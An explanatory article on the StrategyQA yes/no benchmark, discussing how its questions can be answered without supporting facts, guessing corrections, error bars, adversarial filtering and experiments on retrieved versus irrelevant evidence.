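# Answering StrategyQA-style yes/no questions without their supporting facts, and how to check whether a benchmark measures reasoning

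## What a yes/no question with hidden steps tests, and how it can be answered without its facts

StrategyQA is a benchmark for language models: a fixed set of questions with recorded answers, on which researchers compare systems. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* It holds 2,780 questions, all with yes or no as the answer, and their wording mostly leaves out the steps a person would take to answer them. The question in the paper's title is typical. No encyclopaedia entry records whether Aristotle owned a laptop, yet anyone who knows roughly when the philosopher lived can work it out:

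1. When did Aristotle live? (384 to 322 BC.)
2. When did the first laptops appear? (Around 1980.)
3. Do the two overlap? (No.)

Geva and colleagues call such a question implicit. They contrast it with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", which requires the same steps but states them. As a rule of thumb, they count a question as explicit if its steps can be written using only the question's own words, their inflections and function words. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" has no words about dates or lifetimes, so the person answering has to think of comparing them. Both are multi-hop questions, meaning the answer depends on combining two or more separate facts. The list of single-step questions used to reach the answer is called the decomposition.

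The dataset also records the facts and steps that should settle each question. The Allen Institute for AI's StrategyQA page shows the full entry for "Can sunlight travel to the deepest part of the Black Sea?" (no). The entry gives two facts, that the sea is at most 2,212 metres deep and that sunlight does not penetrate water below 1,000 metres. It then lists three steps ending in a comparison, with pointers to the Wikipedia paragraphs that support them. Those facts and paragraphs are the supporting facts, or evidence. The steps are the intended inference, which is the reasoning the dataset's makers meant a correct answer to require.

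A tester can give a model the supporting facts along with the question or withhold them. Without them, the model can still use what it retains from training, which included a great deal of text about Aristotle and about computers. This retained knowledge is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's no-evidence accuracy is the share of questions it gets right when it sees only the question, and on StrategyQA that share was well above one half from the start.

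Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. For StrategyQA, that ability is multi-step reasoning, but the tester sees only yes-or-no answers. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if the results were the capability itself.

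### Four routes to "no"

The model may recall the facts from training and reason from them. It can compare the dates and answer no without writing out the dates or the comparison. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the term latent multi-hop reasoning for recalling single facts and combining them without writing the intermediate answer. In their example, the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that reasons latently recalls that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted that year's Games, but writes only the country.

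A model can instead answer the same example by association. Johansson's name often occurs near "United States", and "United States" is a common answer to questions about countries. A model can use either pattern to get the right answer without working out the year, 1984. Yang and colleagues call the first a subject-object shortcut and the second a relation-object shortcut. By their criterion, a model may be using a shortcut if it can answer correctly after seeing only part of the question. In the Aristotle example, the association is between the two nouns. "Aristotle" often appears with Plato, ethics and Athens, and "laptop" with batteries and screens, so a model that answers no whenever two things seem unrelated will get this question right without using a date.

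A shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer without making the intended inference. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder test conditions. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes a closely related problem called attestation bias, in which a model affirms a statement that is familiar from its training text, regardless of the premise in the prompt.

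Even a better-chosen question can be answered without its facts. Another StrategyQA item, which appears in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, asks whether John Lennon was known to be a good friend to Sasha Obama. The intended steps are again to compare dates, since Lennon died in 1980 and Sasha Obama was born in 2001. The difference in eras is less obvious here, but two famous people picked more or less at random are hardly ever good friends, so "no" is the sensible guess even without the dates.

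The line between association and reasoning is also not sharp. *CODAH* (2019), a multiple-choice test of common sense, includes an answer option in which a man picks up his phone to tell his mother that he doesn't have his phone. One can reject that option without reading the question, but the paper counts telling reasonable answers from ridiculous ones as part of commonsense reasoning. Similarly, one can answer the Aristotle question by arguing that nobody in antiquity had electronics, which is sound and shorter than the argument StrategyQA records. A model that argues this way has reasoned, though not by the intended steps, but it gives the same answer as a model that only registers an odd pair of words without reasoning.

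A model can also answer without the facts by using a dataset artefact, a pattern left by how people made the dataset that gives answers away. StrategyQA's writers received a Wikipedia term and the answer their question should have. Suppose many of them, when asked for a "no", paired an ancient person with a modern device. The form of the question alone would then predict the answer. As an invented example, take a dataset split evenly between yes and no, in which one question in five has this form and nine in ten of those have the answer no. The other four fifths must then be 60% yes and 40% no. A rule that answers no to the ancient-and-modern questions and yes to all others scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 66%, without using any dates. Geva and colleagues took steps against such patterns.

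An artefact raises a score above the majority baseline (the score from always giving the more common answer) only if it changes the best guess for some of the questions. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) sorted a sample of questions by type from *BoolQ*, a set of yes/no questions that people had typed into Google. "Yes" was right for 73.9% of the questions about whether an event took place and for 55.2% of those about definitions. This correlation is real but useless to a guesser, because "yes" was the more common answer for every type.

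Association and artefact are easy to confuse because both work from the surface of the question, but a model learns them from different sources. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes attestation bias to pre-training on general text, and artefacts to the labelled examples of a particular dataset. A sense that Aristotle and laptops do not go together would help with anybody's questions, whereas the ancient-and-modern trick helps only with questions from people who share the dataset writers' habits.

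Finally, the model may remember a published question and its answer. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is the title of a paper that also discusses how to answer it, and StrategyQA's public training file lists each question with its answer, facts and steps. The public test file contains only the questions. If the model was trained on such text, it can recall "no" without working through the steps. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data, whether word for word or reworded.

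Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, uses "contamination" more broadly, to include later discussions of a benchmark and the source documents behind its items. Including source documents fits StrategyQA poorly, because they are Wikipedia paragraphs, and a model learns facts such as when Aristotle lived by training on Wikipedia. Counting that as contamination would erase the difference between remembering a fact and remembering an answer. *Data Contamination* (2022) also distinguishes memorisation from exploitation, since a model can memorise an item without benefiting from it.

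### Missing evidence is not missing reasoning

Of these four routes, only recall followed by reasoning supports the claim that the model did what the question was meant to test. Association, artefacts and memory of the item undermine that claim. A model can take any of these routes when the prompt contains no evidence, so a correct answer doesn't show which one it took. Answering without supplied facts also doesn't show that the model failed to reason, since people can answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" by reasoning from facts they remember.

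A model may not use the supporting facts it is given. Geva and colleagues warn that answering from relevant context does not imply proper reasoning. For example, a model given both Black Sea facts can still answer no because it associates the bottom of a sea with darkness.

The evidence gain, which is accuracy with the supporting facts minus accuracy without them, does not by itself show whether a model reasoned. A gain near zero could come from a model that ignores the evidence and guesses well, or from one that already knew every fact and reasoned from them both times. A large gain may mean only that the model lacked a fact, such as the depth of the Black Sea. Bean and colleagues note that knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate in commonsense tasks, and they propose testing the knowledge directly and adjusting the score for it. With StrategyQA, one could ask the model each single-step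 question separately. If it correctly gives the sea's depth and how far sunlight reaches but misses the combined question, it probably failed to combine the facts. If it gets everything right, reasoning becomes more plausible, though the model could still have reached the final answer by association.

### What two possible answers do to a score

With only two possible answers, a model that guesses is right about half the time. Faulty reasoning is also more likely to go undetected. A model that placed Aristotle in the fifteenth century would still correctly answer that he did not use a laptop, and one that put the bottom of the Black Sea at 1,500 metres would still get its question right despite being wrong by some 700 metres. A question that asked for the depth would have exposed the error. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no answers limit the range of outputs, and accepted this so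 they could concentrate on making the questions complex.

Examiners met the guessing problem long before language models. The standard remedy, which Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, starts from a simple picture: a candidate either knows the answer or guesses at random. Let k be the share of questions the candidate knows and g the chance that a guess is right. Then

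accuracy = k + (1 − k) × g, which gives k = (accuracy − g)/(1 − g).

The formula is still in use. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, uses it to adjust its scores and sets chance at one half for a true-or-false item.

StrategyQA's original baseline scored 63.6% without evidence. With g = 0.5, k is 0.136/0.5, or about 27%. On the 490 test questions, that means roughly 134 known answers and 356 guesses, half of them correct.

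The value of k depends on the choice of g. In the test set, "no" is correct for 53.9% of the questions, so a model that always says no when stuck has g = 0.539, and k falls to about 21%. A model that always says yes when stuck would have g = 0.461 and k of about 32%. Such leanings are common. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, report a moderate lean towards "No" on yes/no questions across the twelve models they examined. Overall accuracy can conceal such a lean, so *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) recommends also reporting whether a model beats chance on the yes questions and on the no questions separately.

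A more serious weakness is that k equals the share of known answers only if all the other answers are pure guesses. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called that assumption "usually totally implausible". Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, expect most candidates to have partial knowledge and to make informed guesses. Language models make similar guesses from associations. The formula converts the 66% score of the invented artefact rule above into 32% "known", even though the rule uses no knowledge of the facts.

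So k is better treated as an upper limit on the share of questions the model answers by sound reasoning than as an estimate of it. The limit holds if the model does at least as well as guessing on the questions it does not reason through. If misleading associations or false beliefs push it below the guessing rate, as misinformation does to Frary's candidates, the true share can be higher than k.

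### How much of a score is luck of the draw

Any benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers might have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen larger pool. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays through the choice of questions, is then

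√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. At about 64% accuracy this comes to about 2.2 percentage points for 490 questions. For 229, a tenth of StrategyQA's public training set, it is about 3.2. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, so 63.6% on the test set means anything from about 59% to 68%. The guessing correction stretches the error along with the score: with g = 0.5 it doubles, and the 27% becomes a range from about 19% to 36%.

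A lead of 9.7 points over the majority baseline is more than four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. Small differences between two conditions, such as with and without evidence, could be due to chance. If two scores near 64% come from separate samples of 490 questions, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so a gap of up to 6 points could be chance. With 229 questions in each sample, so could a gap of nearly 9 points.

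Testing both conditions on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because hard questions tend to lower both scores. Miller recommends computing the standard error from the question-by-question differences. If results in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference on 490 questions falls to about 2.2 points, and a gap has to exceed about 4.3 points to be statistically significant.

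These figures are optimistic for two reasons. The formula assumes the questions are independent, but six people wrote all 490 test questions, and their habits presumably made some of the questions similar. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also show, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, that standard error bars like these are too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and 229 is in or near that range.

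## How StrategyQA was built and what models scored without its evidence

Geva and colleagues wanted short questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning and whose wording doesn't hint at the answer. Earlier projects had collected such questions from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Workers who wrote many questions repeated the same patterns, and those who wrote from a paragraph borrowed its words, which let a model match the question to the paragraph without much reasoning. The team designed a procedure, run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, to prevent both problems.

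### From a Wikipedia term to a full entry

Each question writer saw the title of a popular Wikipedia page (such as "silk"), a one-line description of it, and the required answer, yes or no. Software chose the answer to balance the yes and no totals as collection went on. The writer then made up a question, using memory and web searches, and listed the facts that settle it. There was hardly any text on the screen to copy from. The team also allowed at most five questions per term and kept recruiting new writers.

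A second worker received the question, its answer and the facts, and wrote the decomposition. The facts were meant to keep this worker from merely restating the question as steps. Splitting "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" into "What items did Aristotle use?" and "Is a laptop one of them?", for example, would leave the first step unanswerable, because no source lists everything Aristotle used. For the same reason, the worker had to name a Wikipedia page likely to answer each step.

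Three more workers then separately searched a May 2020 copy of Wikipedia for paragraphs that answer the steps. They marked steps that need no lookup, such as "Is #1 less than #2?", as operations. A full entry cost $4. In all, 29 people wrote questions, 19 wrote decompositions and 54 matched evidence.

This produced 2,835 questions. The team dropped 55 because the decomposition workers had marked the answer as wrong, which left 2,780. It then split these by writer, with 23 people writing the 2,290 training questions and six others writing the 490 test questions. Learning one training writer's quirks therefore doesn't help a model on the test questions, though learning habits that both groups share still can.

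### How well the questions meet their purpose

Two of the paper's authors judged 100 of the training questions. On average, they rated 81 as both multi-step and implicit, the kind of question the benchmark was built to contain. With a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 73% to 89%. Most of the other questions were multi-step but explicit, like "Are sharks faster than crabs?" So perhaps one question in five does not require the model to discover hidden steps.

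The recorded answers were more reliable. Expert reviewers with web access agreed with 94 of 100 answers and disagreed with two. They found the other four ambiguous or could not settle them. A model that reasoned perfectly would still lose a few points on such questions.

The intended reasoning also seems fairly consistent across workers. When two workers separately decomposed the same 50 questions, their decompositions followed the same reasoning path for 44 of them. For another five, the reasoning differed but led to the same answer.

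The evidence is the weakest part of the entries. Experts judged one worker's paragraphs sufficient for 79 of 100 questions. In a separate check, the combined paragraphs from all three workers were sufficient for 88% of questions. A model tested "with the supporting facts" is therefore missing some of them on at least 12% of questions.

To get a human score, the authors answered 100 questions themselves and got 87% right. They could search Wikipedia and could ask to see the decomposition, which they did for 14% of the questions. A typical question has about two steps that need looking up, but they averaged only 1.25 searches per question, so they must have answered some steps from memory. Of their 13 failures, ten came from evidence they could not find and three from ambiguous wording.

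People therefore scored 87% by combining memory with searching. Geva and colleagues did not measure how well people do from memory alone. Comparing the 87% with the score of a model that saw only the question makes the model look worse at reasoning than it is, because the people could look up facts they didn't remember.

### Rejecting questions that models could already answer

Before decomposition, each question had to get past a panel of models, all versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. The team had fine-tuned them (trained them further) on other datasets, mostly of yes/no questions. Five of the models stayed fixed. Three received only the question, and the other two also received paragraphs from an automatic search. The team also ran second copies of the three question-only models and retrained them on the new questions each time another thousand had been collected.

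The filter rejected a question if at least four of the five fixed models answered it correctly, or if all three retrained copies did. The fixed models caught questions that were easy from the start, while retraining allowed the copies to pick up patterns that developed during collection. If writers had often paired ancient people with modern devices, the copies would have learned to answer no, and the filter would have rejected further questions of that kind.

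The filter rejected 3,305 questions, which is 54% of all those written. Some of the rejections were luck. Suppose every model flips a coin. Then

- the chance that at least four of five are right is (5 + 1)/32 = 18.75%;
- the chance that all three copies are right is 1/8 = 12.5%;
- the chance that at least one of these happens, if the two groups are independent, is 1 − 0.8125 × 0.875, or about 29%.

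The models were not independent, which could raise or lower the chance of rejection. If each retrained copy always gave the same answer as its fixed original, and the models otherwise guessed independently, the chance would fall to about 22%. If all eight models always agreed, it would rise to 50%.

The 29% gives a rough count of the questions rejected because of lucky guesses. If the panel rejected every question it knew the answer to and guessed on the rest, the 2,835 questions that passed were 71% of those it guessed on. Lucky guesses would then have eliminated about 1,150 others, or about a third of all rejections. The Allen Institute for AI published 2,821 of the rejected questions alongside the training set, without the facts their writers had listed. These questions never reached the workers who would have added steps and evidence and could have flagged wrong answers, so they lack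 those too.

Filtering also biases the questions that remain. Five models guessing at random would average only 42% on them, because the four-of-five rule removes the questions that at least four of the models happened to get right. So if the filtering models score low on the finished dataset, the filtering itself is part of the reason.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by filtering four other datasets against each of 18 models. Filtering with a stronger model left questions that were harder for every model, but nearly every model fell in the ranking on the set filtered against it. They also tested models on inference problems that people had written to fool particular models, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance on the two rounds of problems written against it. StrategyQA's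 baselines are also RoBERTa models, so an equally capable model of another family might have scored higher on it in 2021.

### Why a filter goes out of date

A filter removes only the questions its own models can answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how little this may protect a benchmark from stronger models. The experiment used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges, but showed only the options. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried each item eight times with the options shuffled, and Ovcharov dropped every item it got right at least five times. Luck alone would remove under 3% of items this way, far fewer than it would under StrategyQA's filter.

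On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Without seeing the question, GPT-5.6 still picked the right option 51.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Most of the weaker models stayed near chance. Ovcharov looked for signs that the strong models had memorised the public examination and found no evidence that this explained their scores. The filter worked against models no better than the one used to build it. StrategyQA's panel consisted of models from 2019 fine-tuned in 2020, so a question that passed it may be easy for almost any model released since.

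One could run the filter again with a current model, but it would keep questions whose recorded answers are wrong, because a model that answers them correctly counts as having failed. Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the filtering model, the less human annotators had agreed on the labels of the remaining items in the two datasets where this could be checked. In StrategyQA, experts disputed or could not settle about 6% of the answers. A filter built on a model that could answer every sound question would leave only questions from that 6%.

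Something like this may have happened to a much harder benchmark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) admitted expert-written questions only if the leading models of the time failed them, with a separate rule for multiple-choice questions to allow for guessing. Selecting for model failure favors faulty questions over sound ones. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine the benchmark's physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept getting wrong. Most of these errors were due to faults in the question or its recorded answer. The model scored 47.3% on the original 202 questions and 78.7% on the 116 that remained after the review. The audit did not isolate the filter's effect, and it also found flawed questions in benchmarks drawn from ordinary physics exercises.

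### The first scores

For the baselines, Geva and colleagues trained RoBERTa on three other datasets in turn: DROP (numerical questions about paragraphs), Twenty Questions (50,000 short commonsense questions) and BoolQ. They then trained the resulting model, RoBERTa*, on StrategyQA's own training questions, separately for each kind of input. The scores below are from 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest. Each score except the majority baseline is an average of seven runs on the 490 test questions. The last column gives the share of the recorded supporting paragraphs that an automatic search returned in its top ten results.

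| Model and input | Accuracy (%) | Supporting paragraphs found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" (majority baseline) | 53.9 | – |
| RoBERTa*, question only | 63.6 | – |
| RoBERTa without the three extra datasets, search on the question | 53.6 | 17.4 |
| RoBERTa*, search on the question | 63.6 | 17.4 |
| RoBERTa*, search on steps written by a model | 61.7 | 19.5 |
| RoBERTa*, search on steps written by people | 62.0 | 28.2 |
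| RoBERTa*, supporting paragraphs | 70.7 | – |
| RoBERTa*, supporting paragraphs and last step, earlier answers not filled in | 65.2 | – |
| RoBERTa*, supporting paragraphs and steps, answered one by one | 72.0 | – |

None of the searches raised accuracy above that of the model that saw only the question. Geva and colleagues attribute this partly to the searches finding few of the right paragraphs. The search method, BM25, ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the query, so it often missed paragraphs that said the same thing in different words. Searching with model-written steps hardly helped, partly because some of the steps were absurd. For "Can a lifeboat rescue people in the Hooke Sea?", the model proposed finding out how deep a lifeboat can dive.

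The bottom half of the table provides a check on the explanation. The supporting paragraphs raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.7%, an evidence gain of 7.1 points. If the gain grew in proportion to the share of paragraphs found, finding 17.4% of them would add 1.2 points and finding 28.2% would add 2. The actual changes were 0 and −1.6 points. The difference between two scores on the same 490 questions has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so both results are compatible with the explanation.

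These findings also fit the view that search results do not help this model at all. The searches found so little that almost no outcome could have been evidence against the authors' explanation.

The 17.4% is also an imperfect measure of how much evidence the model received. It may be too low, because several paragraphs can contain the same fact and only the recorded ones count. Experts who searched by hand, without seeing the decomposition, found just 51% of the recorded paragraphs. The automatic search did about a third as well as the experts, and a third of 7.1 points is 2.4, which is still too small to detect reliably. The 17.4% may also be too high, because the model could take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so some paragraphs that the search found may have been cut off.

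The 7.1-point gain is more than three standard errors from zero, so the supporting paragraphs did make a difference. Geva and colleagues conclude that with good retrieval the model can reason effectively over the retrieved text, which is one possible reason for the gain. The workers who picked the paragraphs also knew the answer, since the team asked them to report wrong answers, and their choices may have hinted at it. A later experiment that replaced the paragraphs with irrelevant ones tests more directly whether the content mattered.

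Even when given the evidence, the model got 29% of the questions wrong. Gaps in the evidence explain only a little of this. If a fifth of the questions lacked a needed paragraph, and the model did no better on those than without evidence, its accuracy on the rest would be about 72.5%. It would still have missed more than a quarter of the questions whose facts it had, which suggests it had trouble reading or combining them.

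The highest score, 72.0%, came from a chain of two models. The first answered the early steps from the supporting paragraphs, and its answers were inserted into the last step, so that "Is #1 less than #2?" became a comparison of two actual depths, which RoBERTa* then answered. This score was 1.3 points higher than with the paragraphs alone, a difference well within chance, though Geva and colleagues take the result as a sign that decompositions are useful. Filling in the earlier answers made a clearer difference. When the model received the last step with its placeholders unfilled, it scored 65.2%, almost 7 points lower.

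### What the question-only score left open

The model without evidence beat the majority baseline by 9.7 points. Geva and colleagues concluded from this that a large language model trained on related datasets can answer some of the questions without retrieving anything, but they did not say how.

RoBERTa was released in 2019, before anyone had written the StrategyQA questions, so its original training cannot have included the test items. Dataset artefacts are harder to rule out, but they seem unlikely to explain the results. The version of RoBERTa without the three extra datasets was trained on the same StrategyQA questions and scored 53.6%, no better than always answering no. If the wording had contained strong patterns, the model should have learned some of them from that training. The questions also look varied, as the most common three-word phrase occurs in about 1% of them, compared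 with 9.2% in HotpotQA, an older multi-hop dataset. This evidence is not conclusive, because the weaker model's input also included mostly irrelevant search results, and the table has no question-only score for it.

RoBERTa* scored ten points higher with the same search results, so its lead over the baseline came with the extra training. That training could have strengthened either of the remaining routes, reasoning from remembered facts or answering by association. DROP gives practice in comparing numbers and dates, which such reasoning often requires. Twenty Questions gives practice in judging quickly whether a property fits a thing, and a model can do much of that by association.

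Asking the model each single-step question separately would help tell the two apart. Geva and colleagues did not run this test, and their dataset does not make it easy, because it records all the steps of each training question but only the last step's answer.

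## Replacing the supporting paragraphs with irrelevant ones

RoBERTa* gained about seven points when it received StrategyQA's supporting paragraphs. If the content of those paragraphs produced the gain, accuracy should fall as irrelevant ones replace them. Liang, Khot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering*, after finding that a better search did not raise accuracy. Their search found 46% of the supporting paragraphs in its top ten results, compared with 22% for the 2021 search on the same questions.

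They therefore simulated searches of different quality. For each question, they took the supporting paragraphs one worker had chosen and randomly replaced some with distractors, which are paragraphs that their search ranked highly but that were not in the recorded evidence. They used five settings, keeping from 20% to 100% of the supporting paragraphs. Each question came with four paragraphs in total, so even the 100% setting often included distractors.

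The team fine-tuned UnifiedQA-large, a question-answering model from 2020, separately for each setting. They split StrategyQA's public training set into 1,855 questions for training, 209 for development and 229 for testing. They ran each setting nine times, with three training runs on each of three random draws of the data. They did the same with HotpotQA, using 458 yes/no test questions and 6,947 whose answer is a short span of text.

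A span can be partly right, so its score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the recorded answer) and recall (the share of the recorded answer's words that the model gave). If the recorded answer is "Delhi" and the model writes "New Delhi", precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1), or about 0.67.

As the share of supporting paragraphs increased from 20% to 100%, F1 on the span questions rose from about 0.3 to 0.7, and accuracy on HotpotQA's yes/no questions rose from 70.9% to 79.8%. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose only from 63% to 66%, which is within the noise.

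With only 229 questions, however, the noise could hide a real gain. If every run used the same questions, and results in the two settings correlate at 0.5, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about −3 to 9 points. HotpotQA's yes/no questions showed a 9-point gain, so the difference between the two yes/no sets is less certain than it looks from the curves, although the difference from the span questions is far too large to be chance.

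The team's best StrategyQA score, 72.5%, came from giving the model all three workers' paragraphs and no distractors. That is 9.5 points above the 20% setting, or about three standard errors, so the supporting paragraphs help when there are no distractors.

### Distractors that helped

Liang and colleagues then changed what the trained models received at test time. For questions whose context held all the supporting paragraphs, they compared four inputs, which were the question with its full context, the question with only the supporting paragraphs, the question with only the distractors, and the question alone.

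The HotpotQA model did worse when only distractors remained. It had learned to use the supporting paragraphs even in the 20% setting, where only about 55 of its training questions came with complete evidence. The StrategyQA model did almost as well with only distractors as with the full context, and much better than with the question alone. The experiments did not show why.

One possible reason is that the model had always received paragraphs in training, so a bare question was unfamiliar input. Another possibility is that some of the distractors, which were the best search results for the question's steps, contained a needed fact that no worker had recorded.

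A later experiment supports the first reason. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-13B on StrategyQA without passages and another with a mixture of good search results, poor ones and passages fetched for other questions. The first copy scored 69.8% on bare questions. The second scored 70.1% with the top Google result and 69.9% with a passage fetched for another question. Passages therefore made almost no difference when each model received the kind of input it was trained on. On 2WikiMQA, a multi-hop dataset scored by F1, the same three conditions gave 42.2, 66.9 and 41.6, so the training did teach the model to use relevant passages. However, the search results may seldom have contained the facts a StrategyQA question needed.

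Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy. Without fine-tuning, and with a few worked examples in its prompt, Llama-2-13B scored 65.6% on questions alone and between 52.7% and 58.4% when random passages were added. With one of these random-passage prompts, it reached no answer on 34% of the questions, each of which was scored as half right. The measured gain from evidence can therefore be much larger when the baseline is irrelevant text than when it is no text.

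### Why the gain might be small

UnifiedQA may not need the supporting facts for some questions because it already knows them, but this can explain only a little of the result. Its accuracy of 63%, corrected for guessing, means that it could work out at most about 26% of the questions, so evidence could have helped with the rest.

The model may instead be unable to use the facts. Liang and colleagues favour this explanation, and they advise researchers to improve answering from the supporting paragraphs before working on search. They found that the StrategyQA model did no better on questions with all their supporting paragraphs than on those with only some. The same kind of model did use the evidence for HotpotQA's yes/no questions, where the wording mostly gives away the steps. This suggests that the StrategyQA model struggles to work out what to do with the facts.

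The paragraphs may also lack the quantity that decides the answer. One StrategyQA question is "Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than Julius Caesar?" The recorded steps are to count each man's children and compare the numbers. The paragraph on Caesar names several children, including an adopted son and a suspected one, so the model has to decide whom to count. The paragraph on Genghis Khan mentions "many other children" but gives no total. Even with both totals, the model would need the unstated rule that a man with more children has more living descendants. Liang and colleagues point out that this rule can fail when one person lived much earlier, and Caesar lived more than twelve centuries before Genghis Khan. A model that merely associates Genghis Khan with having many descendants can answer yes without resolving any of these difficulties.

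Another question is whether the average number of peas in a pod would be enough commas for a billion. Its paragraph gives the number only as "several peas". These examples were chosen by hand, so they don't show how common the problem is. Geva and colleagues' reviewers found the evidence sufficient for most questions, so missing facts alone can hardly explain why the gain is only 3 points, unless the reviewers were too lenient.

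*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that could help distinguish paragraphs that lack the needed facts from a model that fails to use them. It calls a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given this definition and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 cases. If StrategyQA's evidence gain stayed small among the questions with sufficient paragraphs, the model would be at fault.

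### How much the yes/no format hides

Finally, the answer format itself shrinks the gain. Take the guessing formula again, with g as the chance that a guess is right. If evidence raises the share of questions a model can work out from s₀ to s₁, then

evidence gain = (s₁ − s₀) × (1 − g).

With g = 0.5, only half of the improvement shows up in accuracy, because the model was already guessing half of the newly solved questions correctly. For open-ended questions, g is close to zero, so nearly all of the improvement shows up.

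Dividing the gain by the error rate without evidence removes this effect. That error rate is (1 − s₀) × (1 − g), so g cancels and leaves (s₁ − s₀)/(1 − s₀), the share of unsolved questions that the evidence makes solvable. This share is also the proportion by which evidence reduces the model's errors.

Two later studies allow the same calculation. *DEXTER* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in its prompt. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama3-8B on questions converted to multiple choice. The latter also discarded questions when another model judged that the evidence did not clearly support the answer.

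| Study | Questions | Without evidence (%) | With evidence (%) | Gain (points) | Reduction in errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | StrategyQA | 63* | 66 | 3 | 8 |
| | HotpotQA, yes/no | 70.9* | 79.8 | 8.9 | 31 |
| | HotpotQA, text span (F1) | about 30* | about 70 | about 40 | about 57 |
| V and colleagues | StrategyQA | 66.4 | 73.4 | 7.0 | 21 |
| | MuSiQue | 20.9 | 44.3 | 23.4 | 30 |
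| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.1 | 65.6 | 31.5 | 48 |
| Wu and colleagues | StrategyQA | 58.8 | 73.4 | 14.6 | 35 |
| | HotpotQA | 53.8 | 97.8 | 44.0 | 95 |

*With 20% of the supporting paragraphs.

Evidence improves GPT-3.5's score on MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset with open-ended answers, more than three times as much as its score on StrategyQA. But it reduces errors by 30% on MuSiQue and 21% on StrategyQA, so most of the difference in gains comes from guessing and from how much the model already got right. In the other comparisons, StrategyQA still benefits much less from evidence after the correction. Liang and colleagues' two yes/no sets share a format, so the format cannot explain the gap between them, although chance might.

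Scoring can also distort the gain. V and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the recorded answer. Given no worked examples, GPT-3.5 scored 25.3% on StrategyQA without the facts and 35.4% with them. Scores this far below 50% on yes/no questions probably mean that many responses lacked the expected word, so part of the 10-point gain may come from a change in how the model phrased its answers.

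The yes/no format also hides faulty reasoning. Yoran and colleagues inspected 80 StrategyQA questions that Llama-2-13B answered correctly without passages but incorrectly when given irrelevant ones. In about three in ten, the original correct answer already relied on faulty steps. They found no such cases among 80 from Natural Questions, a set of single-fact questions with open-ended answers. The StrategyQA cases are not a random sample, but each had been scored as correct when the model answered without evidence.

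### Models that guess when they could decline

A model that declined to answer whenever it lacked the facts would get fewer questions right by luck when given no evidence. Wu and colleagues included "Uncertain" among the answer options. Qwen2-7B scored 42.4% on StrategyQA without evidence, below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no at random, and 67.0% with it. The gain of nearly 25 points is the largest here for StrategyQA, perhaps because the model sometimes chose "Uncertain" when it had no evidence.

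Models often answer yes/no questions when they should decline. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, told six models to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure, then removed the context or replaced it with text from another question. All six were reluctant to decline yes/no questions, even about details of a research paper they could not see. With no context, GPT-4o declined 46% of the 140 biomedical yes/no questions in BioASQ, and Flan-T5 declined none.

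When unrelated text replaced the context, none of the six models declined to answer any BioASQ question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 33.6%, below the 48.6% it scored with no context. Wen and colleagues found that the unrelated text pushed models towards answering no. On StrategyQA, a model that switched to answering no every time would score about the same as one that guessed.

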